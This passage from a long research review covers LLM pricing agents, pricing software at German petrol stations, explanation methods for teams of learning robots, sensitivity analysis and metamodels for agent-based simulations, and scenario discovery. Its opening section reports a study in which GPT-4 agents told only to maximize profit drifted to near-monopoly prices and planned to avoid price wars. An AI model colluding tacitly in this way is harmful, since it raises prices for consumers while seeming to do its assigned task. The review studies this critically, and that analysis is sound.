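Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two LLM agents in a similar market. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest collusion. The main experiment consisted of 42 runs of 300 periods with GPT-4. Half of the runs used a prompt that repeated the importance of profit, and half used one that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts, but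 the first prompt led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

To investigate why, the researchers split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Using a measure of similarity in meaning, they classed 221 of these as about avoiding a price war. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt.

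They then reset a run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, deleted its other notes and let it choose a price. They repeated this for all 3,024 combinations of three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 periods. The agents set substantially higher prices than they had without the new text. Prices fell when the implanted text was about undercutting or exploring.

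Implanting sentences about price wars gives better evidence than the notes alone, because an agent could write about price wars without the text affecting its prices. But the implanted sentences also include advice against cutting prices sharply or continually undercutting, and the agent may have followed that advice without any concern about a price war. Sentences that mention price wars also make up less than 0.3 percent of the original plans, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original price level they explain.

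Fish and colleagues found that agents tend to follow a rival's price cut with several periods of lower prices, and a rise with higher ones. This pattern is consistent with agents punishing cuts and rewarding rises, but it is only an association, because the agents chose all the prices themselves. Forcing one agent to cut its price would test the response more directly.

### German petrol stations

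Assad and colleagues found higher margins where two competing German petrol stations both used pricing software, which shows that the concern extends beyond simulations. According to Frick, the margins rose gradually over about two years, and they did not change significantly when only one of the competitors adopted the software.

We would expect a gradual rise from programs that learn, but the simulated sellers learn far too slowly to match it. The stations changed prices about once an hour on average. At that rate, a typical session of 850,000 periods would last 97 years, and even Frick's faster algorithm would need nearly six years.

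The mechanism also can't be identified from the margins, because learned punishment, coupling, and software designed to follow a competitor's price could each produce an increase that appears only where both stations use pricing software. Nobody forced a station to cut its price, and even a mistaken cut followed by a return to high prices would fit several explanations. An investigator would need the programs themselves, which Calvano and colleagues suggest competition authorities could subpoena and test in a simulation of the market.

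## Explaining teams of learning agents to human observers

A person working alongside a team of trained robots needs to know, during the job, which robot does which task and with whom, in what order they work, when they will do something, why they haven't done it, and what they will do next. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) point out in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that most methods for explaining learned policies were designed for a single agent.

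Explaining each robot separately and putting the results side by side can mislead. In a hypothetical example, robot 1 fights a fire while robot 2 clears an obstacle in 40 percent of runs, they swap jobs in 30 percent, and they start on the fire together in 30 percent. Robot 1 then goes to the fire first in 70 percent of runs and robot 2 in 60 percent, so separate summaries of what each robot usually does would show both at the fire, even though they split up in 70 percent of runs. Separate summaries also leave out whether two robots meet at an obstacle by chance or because moving it takes two.

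### Summaries of a team with one joint policy

The 2022 method covers teams controlled by a single policy that takes the whole situation as input. A person first chooses yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected a victim. The program then runs the trained team and counts how often one combination of features follows another. These counts give a simplified model of the team. For three search-and-rescue robots, the model had 63 states and 577 transitions.

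Since that is too much to read, the program finds the most probable path from the start to a finished mission and keeps only the moments when robots complete a task. The resulting chart for the three robots has three columns, which show a drone and a ground vehicle rescuing the victim, two ground vehicles removing an obstacle, and the drone fighting a fire.

Even the most probable path can have a low probability. The longest search-and-rescue path had 24 states. If each of its 23 transitions had a probability of 90 percent, the path would occur in only about 9 percent of runs, although other paths might lead to the same chart.

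To answer questions about particular behavior, Boggess and colleagues look for the shortest condition that separates the situations in which the robots do something from those in which they don't. Suppose two robots rescue a victim whenever both detect the victim, whether or not a fire is burning, and never when only one does. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard way of simplifying yes-or-no formulas, merges the cases with and without the fire because they lead to the same result. The answer to "When do they rescue the victim?" is then "when both robots detect the victim".

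The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. In four of nine test settings, it had not answered "when" and "why not" questions after an hour. With filters that removed irrelevant robots and features, it answered every question within four seconds, even for a warehouse with 19 robots. But the filters rely on human knowledge of the domain, including which robots a task requires. If an answer correctly includes the fact that a rescue takes two robots, the analyst may have supplied that fact in advance.

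### Questions about the order of a plan

An observer may also ask why the robots don't follow a different plan, such as removing the obstacle before fighting the fire. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) presents a program that translates the plan into a logical formula and searches the model of the team for a path that satisfies it. If there is none, the program runs the team again from the states that got furthest through the plan. If it still finds no path, it explains the first task that fails, makes the smallest change to the plan that fixes it, and repeats the search until the plan works.

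In one example, a user wants robots I and II to remove an obstacle, then robot I to rescue a victim, and then robots II and III to fight a fire. The first answer is that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and the second is that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. In tests with up to nine agents, answers about unworkable plans took between 2 seconds and about 2 minutes.

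A "no" from this method means the plan did not appear in the sampled runs. Boggess and colleagues treat a "yes" as proof, because every transition in the model comes from a real run. But the model records which tasks each robot has finished, not where the robots are, so it can join the beginning of one run to the end of another and produce a plan the robots might never carry out.

### Partial orders for robots that decide separately

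Many robots act only on what they can see locally, with no shared clock. Each robot's log gives the order of its own tasks, but the order across robots may be unclear. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, handle this with a diagram that shows only the order the logs establish. An invented run with two robots and three tasks shows how the algorithm works:

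1. It extracts each robot's task sequence from its log. Robot 1 has obstacle, fire, victim. Robot 2 has obstacle, victim.
2. It merges shared tasks. The obstacle and the victim each become one node labelled with both robots, and the fire becomes a node labelled with robot 1.
3. It draws arrows from a starting point to each robot's first task, and from each task to the robot's next one. Robot 1 gives start → obstacle → fire → victim, and robot 2 adds obstacle → victim.
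4. It removes redundant arrows. The arrow obstacle → victim goes, because the route through the fire already puts the obstacle before the victim.

The result is a *Hasse diagram*, which shows a partial order without redundant arrows. In this run, it is a single line. Suppose that in another run robot 1 fights the fire, robot 2 clears the obstacle, and then they rescue the victim together. Arrows lead from the fire and from the obstacle to the victim, but no arrow joins the fire and the obstacle, because neither robot did both, so the diagram does not specify which of the two came first.

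To answer a "when" question, the program marks every task that has no path to or from the task in question as uncertain. It counts uncertain tasks as done, so as not to miss a possible requirement, and then looks for the shortest condition as before. Certain conditions appear with "must" and uncertain ones with "may". For a "why not" question, it compares the user's situation with the successful cases and reports the smallest difference. The second run would give answers like these:

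| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do both robots rescue the victim? | Both must take part, and the fire and obstacle must be dealt with. |
| When does robot 1 fight the fire? | Robot 1 must take part, and the obstacle *may* need to be cleared. |
| Why don't they rescue the victim when only the fire is out? | The obstacle must be cleared. |
| What do they do after the fire is out? | They rescue the victim, and *may* also clear the obstacle. |

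"Must" is too strong for this evidence. An arrow records only that one task came before another, and Robot 1 may have fought the fire first because it was closer. In Pearl's terms, this is association. An investigator could test whether the order is required by starting both robots beside the victim while the fire burns. "May" is ambiguous because it covers both an order that matters but is unknown and an order that makes no difference. A shared clock would show which task came first, but not whether the order mattered.

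When asked what comes after a given task, the program lists every task that directly follows it in any sampled run, and presents them all as certain. In a foraging game with nine tasks, it listed eight as certain to come next, which does little to help someone predict the next task.

### How large the summaries become

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. The largest settings had nine robots with seven or nine tasks, and four robots with 19 tasks. Every summary and explanation took less than a second to produce. For comparison, they adapted a single-agent method that draws a separate graph of each robot's task sequences.

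With nine search-and-rescue robots and seven tasks, the average diagram had 8 nodes and about 8 arrows, while the separate graphs had 534 nodes and 525 arrows. This comparison favors the diagrams because each diagram covers one run, while the graphs cover 100. All 100 runs produced different diagrams, so showing every one would take 800 nodes. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram as representative, but in this case there was no most frequent diagram.

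A more serious limit appears in the 19-task warehouse, where the answer to a "when" question had 153 uncertain conditions (things that may need to happen) and no certain ones. This reflects how independently the robots worked, but nobody could plan around so many possibilities.

### What the user studies show

All three papers include user studies in which every participant tried both the new method and a simpler one, with the order or combination varying between participants. Participants, recruited through university mailing lists, answered questions about search-and-rescue robots and earned bonuses for correct answers. They also rated each method from 1 to 5 on understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability and trust.

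| Study | Participants | Compared with | Average correct answers | Ratings that were significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, charts | 116 | Animations | 1.8 vs 0.9 of 2 | Completeness only |
| 2022, answers to questions | 116 | The same method without filters | 5.2 vs 2.3 of 6 | All seven |
| 2023, questions about plans | 88 | Adapted single-agent method | 3.1 vs 0.6 of 4 | Understanding, satisfaction, detail, actionability |
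| 2026, summaries | 20 | Separate graphs | 4.25 vs 3.1 of 6 | Completeness only |
| 2026, answers to questions | 21 | Merged single-agent answers | Significantly higher for "when", "why not" and "what" | All seven |

People consistently answered more questions correctly with the new methods. The improvement was large in most of the studies, and in the 2026 work people took no longer to respond. This is good evidence that explanations of a small cooperative team should cover the team's joint behavior.

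The ratings are less consistent. In the 2026 summary study, participants scored better with the new summaries but did not rate them significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail, actionability, reliability or trust. With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Only the completeness ratings were significantly higher, and that evidence is weak. If the seven ratings were independent, testing each at a 5 percent threshold would give about a 30 percent chance of at least one false positive. Participants also learned their scores before rating the summaries, which could have influenced their ratings. They saw a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules rather than the Hasse diagram, so the study did not test whether people can read the diagram.

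The large gaps in accuracy partly reflect what the simpler explanations left out. In the 2023 study, participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would give about 2 correct answers out of 4, so an average of 0.6 correct suggests that the simpler explanations misled people or left them unsure. Those explanations covered only the first problem with a plan, but the answer in the published example depends on the second. In the 2026 study, one published question includes "maybe" as a possible answer, but only the new method could express uncertainty. The results therefore show only that people can use the missing information once they have it, not that their understanding improves in general.

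These studies also don't show that the explanations are faithful. The published questions are about what follows "based on the explanation", so a person can answer them correctly by reading the explanation carefully. A stronger study would check predictions against new runs of the robots and give some participants a fluent but false explanation. None of these studies tested people's understanding of large teams or of agents that try to deceive each other. The 2026 explanation study used four robots and four tasks.

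People also may not always find contrasts easier to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict how one agent would move through a maze. Some explanations described the agent's whole policy, and others described only how it differed from a policy that participants had memorized. When the complete explanations were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, they generally led to faster responses or lower perceived difficulty. When they were larger, there was no significant difference. The results exclude 36 of the 87 participants, who failed the practice questions, and the contrasts covered whole policies rather than single "why not" questions. The study is therefore not direct evidence against the robot explanations.

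### Copying a team into decision trees

Researchers can replace each agent's neural network with a policy that people can read, instead of summarizing the agent's behavior. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses decision trees that reach an action after at most six comparisons, each between one observed quantity and a threshold. A tree of this depth can still have 64 endpoints.

To train a tree, the method lets it act, records what the original network would have done in each situation, and fits a new tree to those choices. It gives more weight to situations in which a bad action would do more harm. A simpler version, IVIPER, trains each tree alongside teammates that still use their networks. This can fail when the whole team switches to trees, because each tree has learned to work with networks. MAVIPER grows the trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the teammates'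 finished trees will do. It drops training situations in which too few agents would choose correctly, since one correct action may achieve little if the others are wrong.

In one game, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary cannot tell which one is real. Each MAVIPER defender mostly used information about a different target, whereas both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real one. This overlap explains why the IVIPER defenders coordinated poorly, and it would be hard to see from either tree alone. Against a range of opponents, the IVIPER defenders succeeded 33 percent of the time and the MAVIPER defenders 77 percent.

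In three small environments, Milani and colleagues replaced a single agent with a tree and kept at least 75 percent of the original performance in most settings. They measured performance rather than how often the tree and the agent made the same choices, so a tree could score well with a different strategy.

A tree that controls a robot shows exactly how the robot chooses its actions, but if the tree only imitates a network that is still in control, it may be wrong about any particular choice. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classifies MAVIPER as a surrogate, a readable model that imitates an opaque one, but Milani and colleagues intend the trees to replace the networks. They assume that small trees are readable, and their experiments measure the agents' performance, not how well people understand the trees.

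### Building agents around concepts

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) builds agents that must first estimate concepts a person can understand, such as a teammate's orientation, and then choose actions from those estimates. Because the estimates are part of the policy, an investigator can change one and see whether the team does worse. If changing an agent's estimates about its teammates hurts performance, the agent was relying on those teammates; otherwise, it was probably acting independently.

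These interventions can also reveal agents' roles. In a game of capture the flag, one red agent did worse only when Grupen changed its concepts about the blue attacker and its own flag, which identified it as a defender. Its teammate depended on concepts about both opponents and both flags, which identified it as an attacker. Interventions give stronger causal evidence than a summary of past runs, although the changed concepts may put agents in situations they never met in training. The method also requires someone to choose the concepts before training, and a network may learn to pass information through routes that bypass the concepts.

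In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) let the agents learn their own concepts, so researchers don't have to choose them. Each agent turns its past observations into concepts and uses them to estimate the value of each action. During training, the agents' combined concepts must also contain enough information to reconstruct the state of the whole game. The method won more often than several established ones on difficult StarCraft maps, but win rates don't measure interpretability.

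The evidence for interpretability is weaker. The learned concepts form separate clusters when plotted, but the plot doesn't show what a cluster means to a person. A second analysis matches concepts to features such as particular enemies, but its matching rule assigns every feature to exactly one concept, so the match looks neat partly because of the rule.

Sun and colleagues also describe one StarCraft game in which agent 1 supports agent 3 from a distance while agent 3 chases an enemy. They report a "clear dependency asymmetry" because agent 1's dependence on agent 3 rises to 0.541. With two teammates, an even split would be 0.5, so the change is small. It is also unclear whether the concepts they link to this behavior caused it. They could test this by changing a concept during the game, as Grupen did, and checking whether agent 1 still supports agent 3.

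## Sensitivity analysis and metamodels for agent-based simulations

The builders of an agent-based model know every rule its agents follow, and they can change any rule and run the model again, which most investigators of real systems can't do. But they usually don't know what system-level behavior the rules will produce. In Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, agents of different types live on a grid, and an agent moves to a random empty cell when too many of its neighbors belong to another type. Mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighborhoods, but the builders can't tell from the rule alone how crowded the grid must be for this to happen.

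For the booksellers, multiplying two factors was enough to tell whether prices would climb. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, point out that most modellers have no such formula and often struggle to judge whether their results are robust. *Sensitivity analysis* helps them judge this by changing a model's inputs and measuring how its outputs respond. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a survey of two journals that found no serious sensitivity analysis in 88 percent of the papers from 2009 and 76 percent of those from 2010.

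### From one input at a time to Sobol indices

The method that needs the fewest simulation runs is to vary *one factor at a time*. The modeller picks a baseline, moves one input across its range while holding the others fixed, and plots the output. Trying ten values for each of 14 inputs takes 140 runs. The plots show whether the output changes steadily or jumps, but only near the baseline.

Changing one input at a time can make important inputs look irrelevant. Suppose *Y* = *X*₁ × *X*₂, where the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. At the center of the range, where both inputs are 0, changing either one alone leaves *Y* at 0. A modeller who starts there would conclude that neither input matters, even though they alone determine *Y*. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) recommends a faster local method that calculates the output's response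 to tiny changes in every input, but those responses are also zero at the center.

*Morris screening* repeats the one-input change from many random starting points. At each one, the modeller moves every input in turn by a fixed step and divides the change in output by the step. For *X*₁ in the example, the result is the value of *X*₂ at that point. These results average about 0 because positive and negative values cancel. Their absolute values average about 1/2, which shows that *X*₁ matters, and their wide spread shows that its effect is not constant. With 14 inputs and ten starting points, this takes 150 runs.

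*Sobol indices* divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The *first-order index* of an input is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew that input's value:

*S*ᵢ = Var( E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] ) / Var(*Y*)

The *total index* is the share that would remain, on average, if we knew every other input:

*T*ᵢ = E[ Var(*Y* | all inputs except *X*ᵢ) ] / Var(*Y*)

If the inputs are independent, the difference between the two is the part of the input's influence that comes from interactions with other inputs.

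In the example, *Y* averages 0 whatever the value of *X*₁, because *X*₂ is as often negative as positive. Knowing *X*₁ doesn't improve our best guess of *Y*, so the first-order index of *X*₁ is 0. The variance of *Y* is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If we know *X*₂, the remaining variance is *X*₂²/3, which also averages 1/9, so the total index of *X*₁ is 1. *X*₂ has the same two indices. The total indices add up to 2 because both inputs are necessary for all of the variation, just as both agents were necessary for the fraudulent payment. Shapley values applied to variance would give each input half of the variance.

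The indices also depend on the ranges the modeller chooses. If *X*₂ runs from 0 to 1 instead, the first-order index of *X*₁ rises from 0 to 0.75, and the total index of *X*₂ falls from 1 to 0.25, although the formula for *Y* is the same.

To estimate the indices, the modeller draws two random sets of *N* settings. For each input, they copy the first set and replace only that input's values with those from the second. Comparing the original runs with the copies shows how much the output changes when that input alone changes. With *d* inputs, this takes *N*(*d* + 2) runs, and *N* ranges from hundreds to thousands. A model with 14 inputs and *N* = 1,000 needs 16,000 runs. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes an analysis of a dengue model with seven inputs that took about 16,000 runs, and an analysis of a COVID-19 model that took over 10,000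 even though it covered only two to four of the model's 14 inputs.

### Random runs and sudden changes

ABMs usually include randomness, so two runs with the same inputs can produce different results. The modeller therefore has to repeat each setting and average the results. With 20 repetitions per setting, the 16,000 runs become 320,000.

Many ABMs also have thresholds where the outcome changes abruptly, for example from a stable population to extinction. A Sobol index summarizes an input's influence in one number, so an index of 0.4 could reflect a steady effect or a sudden collapse. The thesis *Sensitivity analysis methodologies for analysing emergence using agent-based models* tests several methods on a model of agents that compete for a renewable resource. Traditional methods were insufficient because the model had tipping points and other strongly nonlinear responses, but varying one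 factor at a time helped detect the tipping points. The thesis recommends starting with one-factor plots and preferably adding a method that covers the whole range of inputs.

### When the inputs are rules

Modellers can vary an agent's speed from 1 to 10, but a rule such as "the most senior person decides" has no numerical range. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore list a model's rules alongside its numbers, choose alternatives for each, and run combinations of them. They tried this on the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of decisions in organizations. In their version, people, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide move around a grid. People can solve the problems they meet only if their combined ability, multiplied by the efficiency of the best available solution, exceeds the problems' total difficulty. The model's inputs include numbers, such as ability, and rules, such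 as whether a hierarchy limits who may take part in a decision. One of the non-numerical elements affected the results most, and an analysis of the numbers alone would have missed it.

Some inputs to a simulation exist only when another input takes certain values. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) studies the farming simulation MAELIA, where a third dose of fertilizer has a size and a date only if the farmer fertilizes three times. The usual Sobol procedure would assign a third dose to farmers who fertilize once. Using default values for the inputs that don't apply avoids these impossible settings but distorts the Sobol indices.

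Pianet and colleagues instead measured whether settings with similar choices produce similar outputs, using a definition of similarity that accounts for which choices exist. They simulated winter wheat on one type of plot under 5,000 settings of 14 inputs, and averaged the results for each setting over ten years of weather. Fertilizer doses accounted for 66 percent of the measured influence on yield. For nitrogen loss, doses accounted for 46.9 percent and their timing for another 23.7 percent. Harvest date had the largest single influence on soil carbon, at 25.8 percent.

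An input that is often absent can't have much influence over the whole sample, so they also calculated adjusted shares, meant to show how much each dose matters when a farmer applies it. For yield, the adjustment reverses the ranking:

| Fertilizer dose | Settings that include it | Share of influence on yield | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 19.0% | 6.6% |
| Second | 50% | 20.6% | 16.1% |
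| Third | 25% | 8.7% | 28.0% |

Most of this reversal comes from the adjustment itself. It divides each share by the square of the dose's frequency, which multiplies the third dose's share by 16 and the first dose's by about 1.8, and then rescales the results. The third dose would overtake the second as long as its original share was more than a quarter as large as the second's. Pianet and colleagues argue that comparing two settings is informative about a dose only if both include it. But their measure also treats a setting with the dose and one without it as maximally different, so some of the third dose's influence may come from whether it is applied rather than from its size.

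Pianet and colleagues replaced farmers who react to soil and weather with farmers who follow a fixed schedule, because varying the farmers' decision rules would have covered the possible schedules unevenly. The study therefore does not vary decision rules, despite its title. Its results explain how a wheat field responds to a schedule, but explain little about how farmers' decisions affect each other.

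### Replacing the simulation with a metamodel

Since thousands of runs are often too expensive, many modellers fit a *metamodel*, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulation's output from its inputs. They typically proceed in four steps:

1. Choose settings that cover the inputs evenly. A common design, the *Latin hypercube*, divides each input's range into as many slices as there are settings and uses each slice once.
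2. Run the simulation at these settings, with repetitions, and fit the metamodel to the results.
3. Compare the metamodel's predictions with simulation runs that played no part in the fitting.
4. Calculate Sobol indices, Shapley values or plots from the metamodel, which can make thousands of predictions in the time of one simulation run.

A popular plot for the last step is the *partial dependence plot*, which shows the average prediction for each value of one input. For *Y* = *X*₁ × *X*₂, it is a flat line at zero, which hides the interaction. *Individual conditional expectation* curves reveal the interaction by drawing a separate line for each setting of the other inputs. In the example, they form a fan of rising and falling lines.

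*Using Machine Learning to Emulate Agent-Based Simulations* (Angione, Silverman and Yaneske, 2020) compared nine types of metamodel on a simulation of social care in the UK. Neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (sequences of decision trees that correct earlier errors) outperformed the widely used Gaussian processes in most scenarios. Neural networks were the most accurate when they had many simulation runs to learn from, but they took longer to train. Angione and colleagues stress that a metamodel cannot fully replace the simulation, and that researchers should run the original to test its assumptions against new data.

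### Sixteen metamodels of segregation

In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to the Schelling model. They varied five inputs: the number of agent types, the density of agents, the intolerance threshold at which agents move, the distance agents can see, and the size of the grid. They ran each of 200 settings five times, which took about a day and a half. In 546 of the 1,000 runs, the agents settled within 1,000 steps.

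They trained 16 types of metamodel on 50 of the settings and tested them on the other 150. The first task was to predict whether the agents would settle. The best metamodels scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The second task was to predict *sparsity*, the average ratio of different neighbors and empty cells to similar neighbors, with each agent counted as its own neighbor. The typical error was 4.31 for the best metamodel, 6.35 for a quadratic formula, and 11.75 for the worst metamodel.

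Saves and colleagues conclude that a metamodel trained on about 50 settings reproduced segregation accurately. That conclusion is fair for settling but overstates the accuracy for sparsity. Sparsity averaged about 7.6 over all runs, and even the best typical error was more than half of that. A few nearly empty grids may cause much of this error, because a lone agent that can see far has hundreds of empty cells around it and only itself as a similar neighbor.

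The five-run averages may also be noisier than the study suggests. Saves and colleagues report that sparsity varied by about 22.5 percent between runs of the same setting, and that averaging five runs reduced the error to about 4 percent. If both figures are averages over the same settings, the error after averaging should be about 10 percent.

In most of the more accurate metamodels, intolerance had the most influence on whether agents settle, and density had the most influence on sparsity. But Shapley values calculated from the 16 metamodels fell into two groups, with other effects, such as that of grid size on sparsity, weighted more heavily in the second. A random forest and gradient-boosted trees predicted settling almost equally well, with scores of 0.83 and 0.82, yet their explanations belonged to different groups. Saves and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases the explanations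 "characterize the surrogate rather than the underlying Schelling model".

One proposal is to trust explanations on which several accurate but different metamodels agree. This is a reasonable filter, because metamodels with similar predictions did tend to give similar explanations. But all 16 metamodels learned from the same 50 settings, so if those settings missed a threshold, the metamodels could agree and still be wrong.

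### Foxes, bandicoots and hunters

In *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) used a less computationally demanding analysis to decide where to concentrate most of their simulation runs. In their simulation, bandicoots eat grass, foxes eat bandicoots, and hunters kill both in certain areas. A run ends with both species alive, only the bandicoots alive, or both extinct.

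They first ran the model five times at each of 650 combinations of values for 13 inputs, for a total of 3,250 runs. Both species died out in 60 percent of the runs and coexisted in 13 percent. A linear model explained 43 percent of the variation, and the largest factor was the share of grassland open to hunting. A decision tree placed the main threshold for that share at about 31 percent. The tree is a simple method related to scenario discovery, which searches runs for conditions that produce a chosen outcome.

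Saves and colleagues then narrowed three input ranges to exclude areas where extinction was almost certain, and ran 650 new settings 20 times each, for 13,000 runs. Coexistence rose to 58 percent of runs. A neural network trained on these runs predicted the outcome correctly 80.1 percent of the time. No metamodel could be right every time, because runs with the same settings can end differently by chance. They estimated the highest achievable accuracy at 89.6 percent, the share of runs that matched the median outcome for their setting. Always predicting coexistence would be right 58 percent of the time, so the network achieved about 70 percent of the possible improvement over that baseline.

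The linear model and the Sobol indices, calculated from the network's predicted probability of coexistence, gave very different rankings:

| Input | Linear model | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy bandicoots gain from eating | 0.09% | 7.6% | 45.9% |
| Share of grassland open to hunting | 3.00% | 4.7% | 38.7% |
| Energy foxes gain from eating | 2.86% | 2.2% | 28.6% |
| Share of land that is grassland | 0.04% | 5.2% | 27.4% |
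| Fox hunting quota | 4.11% | 2.1% | 21.8% |
| Plant growth rate | 0.85% | 5.8% | 17.8% |

Foxes and hunting rank highest in the linear model, but the bandicoots' energy ranks highest by total index. About 69 percent of the variance in the network's predictions comes from interactions between inputs. For example, more hunting land makes coexistence more likely when bandicoots gain a lot of energy from food and less likely when they gain little. As in the product example, one input determines the direction of another's effect, so averaging over all settings hides much of the influence of both.

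The columns aren't fully comparable. The linear model was fitted to individual runs, including their random variation, while the Sobol indices describe predicted probabilities, which exclude most of that variation. Narrowing the parameter ranges also changed the results. The share of land open to hunting explained 25.7 percent of the variation in the first linear analysis but 3 percent in the second, because the second excluded most of the settings in which hunting wiped out the animals. Hunting is therefore a major cause of extinction across the full range but, by the linear measure, a minor one within the narrower range.

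### Where explanations of a metamodel fail

In the bandicoot study, most of the network's errors occurred near the boundary between coexistence and the extinction of the foxes. In the Schelling study, the estimated uncertainty in predictions about settling peaked near the level of intolerance at which the outcome changes. Explanations are most interesting near these boundaries, because a small change in an input can have a large effect there.

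Suppose a simulated population always survives if hunting covers less than 18 percent of the land and always dies out above that, and the modeller has run the simulation only at 10 and 20 percent. A smooth metamodel that fits both runs perfectly may predict that each extra percentage point of hunting lowers the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. In the simulation, an increase from 11 to 12 percent has no effect on survival, while an increase from 17 to 19 percent kills the population. A decision tree would include a jump but would normally place it at 15 percent, halfway between the two runs.

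More runs narrow the gap, but slowly when there are many inputs. Testing every combination of just a low and a high value for each input takes 32 settings for the five Schelling inputs and 8,192 for the 13 bandicoot inputs. The two studies trained their metamodels on 50 and 650 settings, respectively. A metamodel can have a good average score and still have this problem, because a boundary may occupy only a small part of the input space.

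A fixed number of repetitions also gives the least precise estimates near a boundary. Saves and colleagues chose 20 repetitions because the average setting needed about that many to estimate its mean outcome to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for coexistence. A setting where half the runs end in extinction and half in coexistence would need 96, and with 20 its margin of error is about 0.22.

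Estimates of uncertainty can show where to run the simulation again, although a peak in uncertainty may reflect a lack of nearby runs instead of a real threshold. The most direct check is to change the input in the simulation and see whether the outcome changes as the metamodel predicts. Testing ten supposed thresholds in the Schelling model, with five runs on each side, would take 100 runs, or less than four hours at the study's average speed.

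## Scenario discovery and the step from simulation to the real system

A Sobol index averages an input's influence over all settings, but preventing a market crash or an extinction requires knowing the conditions under which it happens. *Scenario discovery* searches many simulation runs for simple input conditions under which an outcome of interest occurs. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, developed it in the early 2000s. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes its purpose as finding the future conditions in which a policy may fail, so that decision-makers can hedge against them.

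### Peeling away the runs that don't matter

The usual algorithm is the *patient rule induction method* (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. The modeller first runs the simulation at settings spread across the range of every input and marks each run as interesting or not. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, describe the search that follows:

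1. PRIM starts with a box that contains all the runs.
2. For each numerical input, it considers cutting a thin slice of runs, often 5 or 10 percent, from the top or bottom of the box. For an input with categories, such as the agents' decision rule, it considers dropping each category.
3. It makes the cut that most raises the share of interesting runs in the box.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the box would become too small.
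5. The analyst chooses one of the boxes produced along the way, and may set its runs aside and search the rest for a second box.

The method is "patient" because each cut removes few runs, so one poor cut does little damage.

Analysts judge a box by its *coverage*, the share of all interesting runs that fall inside it, and its *density*, the share of runs inside it that are interesting. Suppose the interesting runs are the 100 out of 1,000 that fail, and a box of 120 runs contains 80 of them. Its coverage is 80/100, or 80 percent, and its density is 80/120, or 67 percent, compared with a failure rate of 10 percent in the whole sample. Narrowing the box to 50 runs that all fail would raise the density to 100 percent but lower the coverage to 50 percent. Analysts also prefer boxes with few conditions, because these are easier to understand and act on.

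Categorical inputs need extra care because removing one category can discard many runs at once. Suppose 333 of the 1,000 runs use a decision rule under which only 20 fail, and the 50 runs at the low end of another input include no failures. Removing the 333 runs raises the failure rate from 10 percent to 12.0 percent, while removing the 50 runs raises it to only 10.5 percent. The simplest version of PRIM chooses the larger increase, so it would remove the 333 runs and lose 20 failures. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend dividing the increase by the number of runs removed, which favors removing the 50 runs. In an energy model with 46 inputs of mixed types and 20,000 runs, this change produced boxes with better coverage and density.

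A single box can only describe conditions that all hold at once. One box is enough for the fraudulent payment, which happens when the first agent proposes it and the second approves it. The deleted table needs two boxes, because either agent's command was enough to delete it.

### When a renewable energy policy becomes expensive

In 2010, Bryant and Lempert applied scenario discovery to a proposal that renewable sources should supply 25 percent of US electricity and motor fuel by 2025. They wanted to know when the policy would become unacceptably expensive. They varied nine inputs over 882 runs of an existing economic model, and costs were too high in 89 of them. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on the same data, with small numerical differences that don't affect the overall conclusions. These are three of the boxes it found:

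| Box | Conditions | Runs inside | High-cost runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the search | 6 | 45 | 45 | 50.6% | 100% |
| Analyst's choice | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Analyst's choice with one condition dropped | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76.4% | 71.6% |

The three conditions in the last box are a supply of low-cost biomass below about 756 million tons, a price above $150 per ton for biomass beyond that supply, and drivers who reduce their fuel use only slightly when prices rise. Together they plausibly explain why the policy becomes expensive, which a ranking of the nine inputs would not do. But the density of 71.6 percent is not a forecast, because the runs cover the input ranges evenly, even though some values may be more likely than others.

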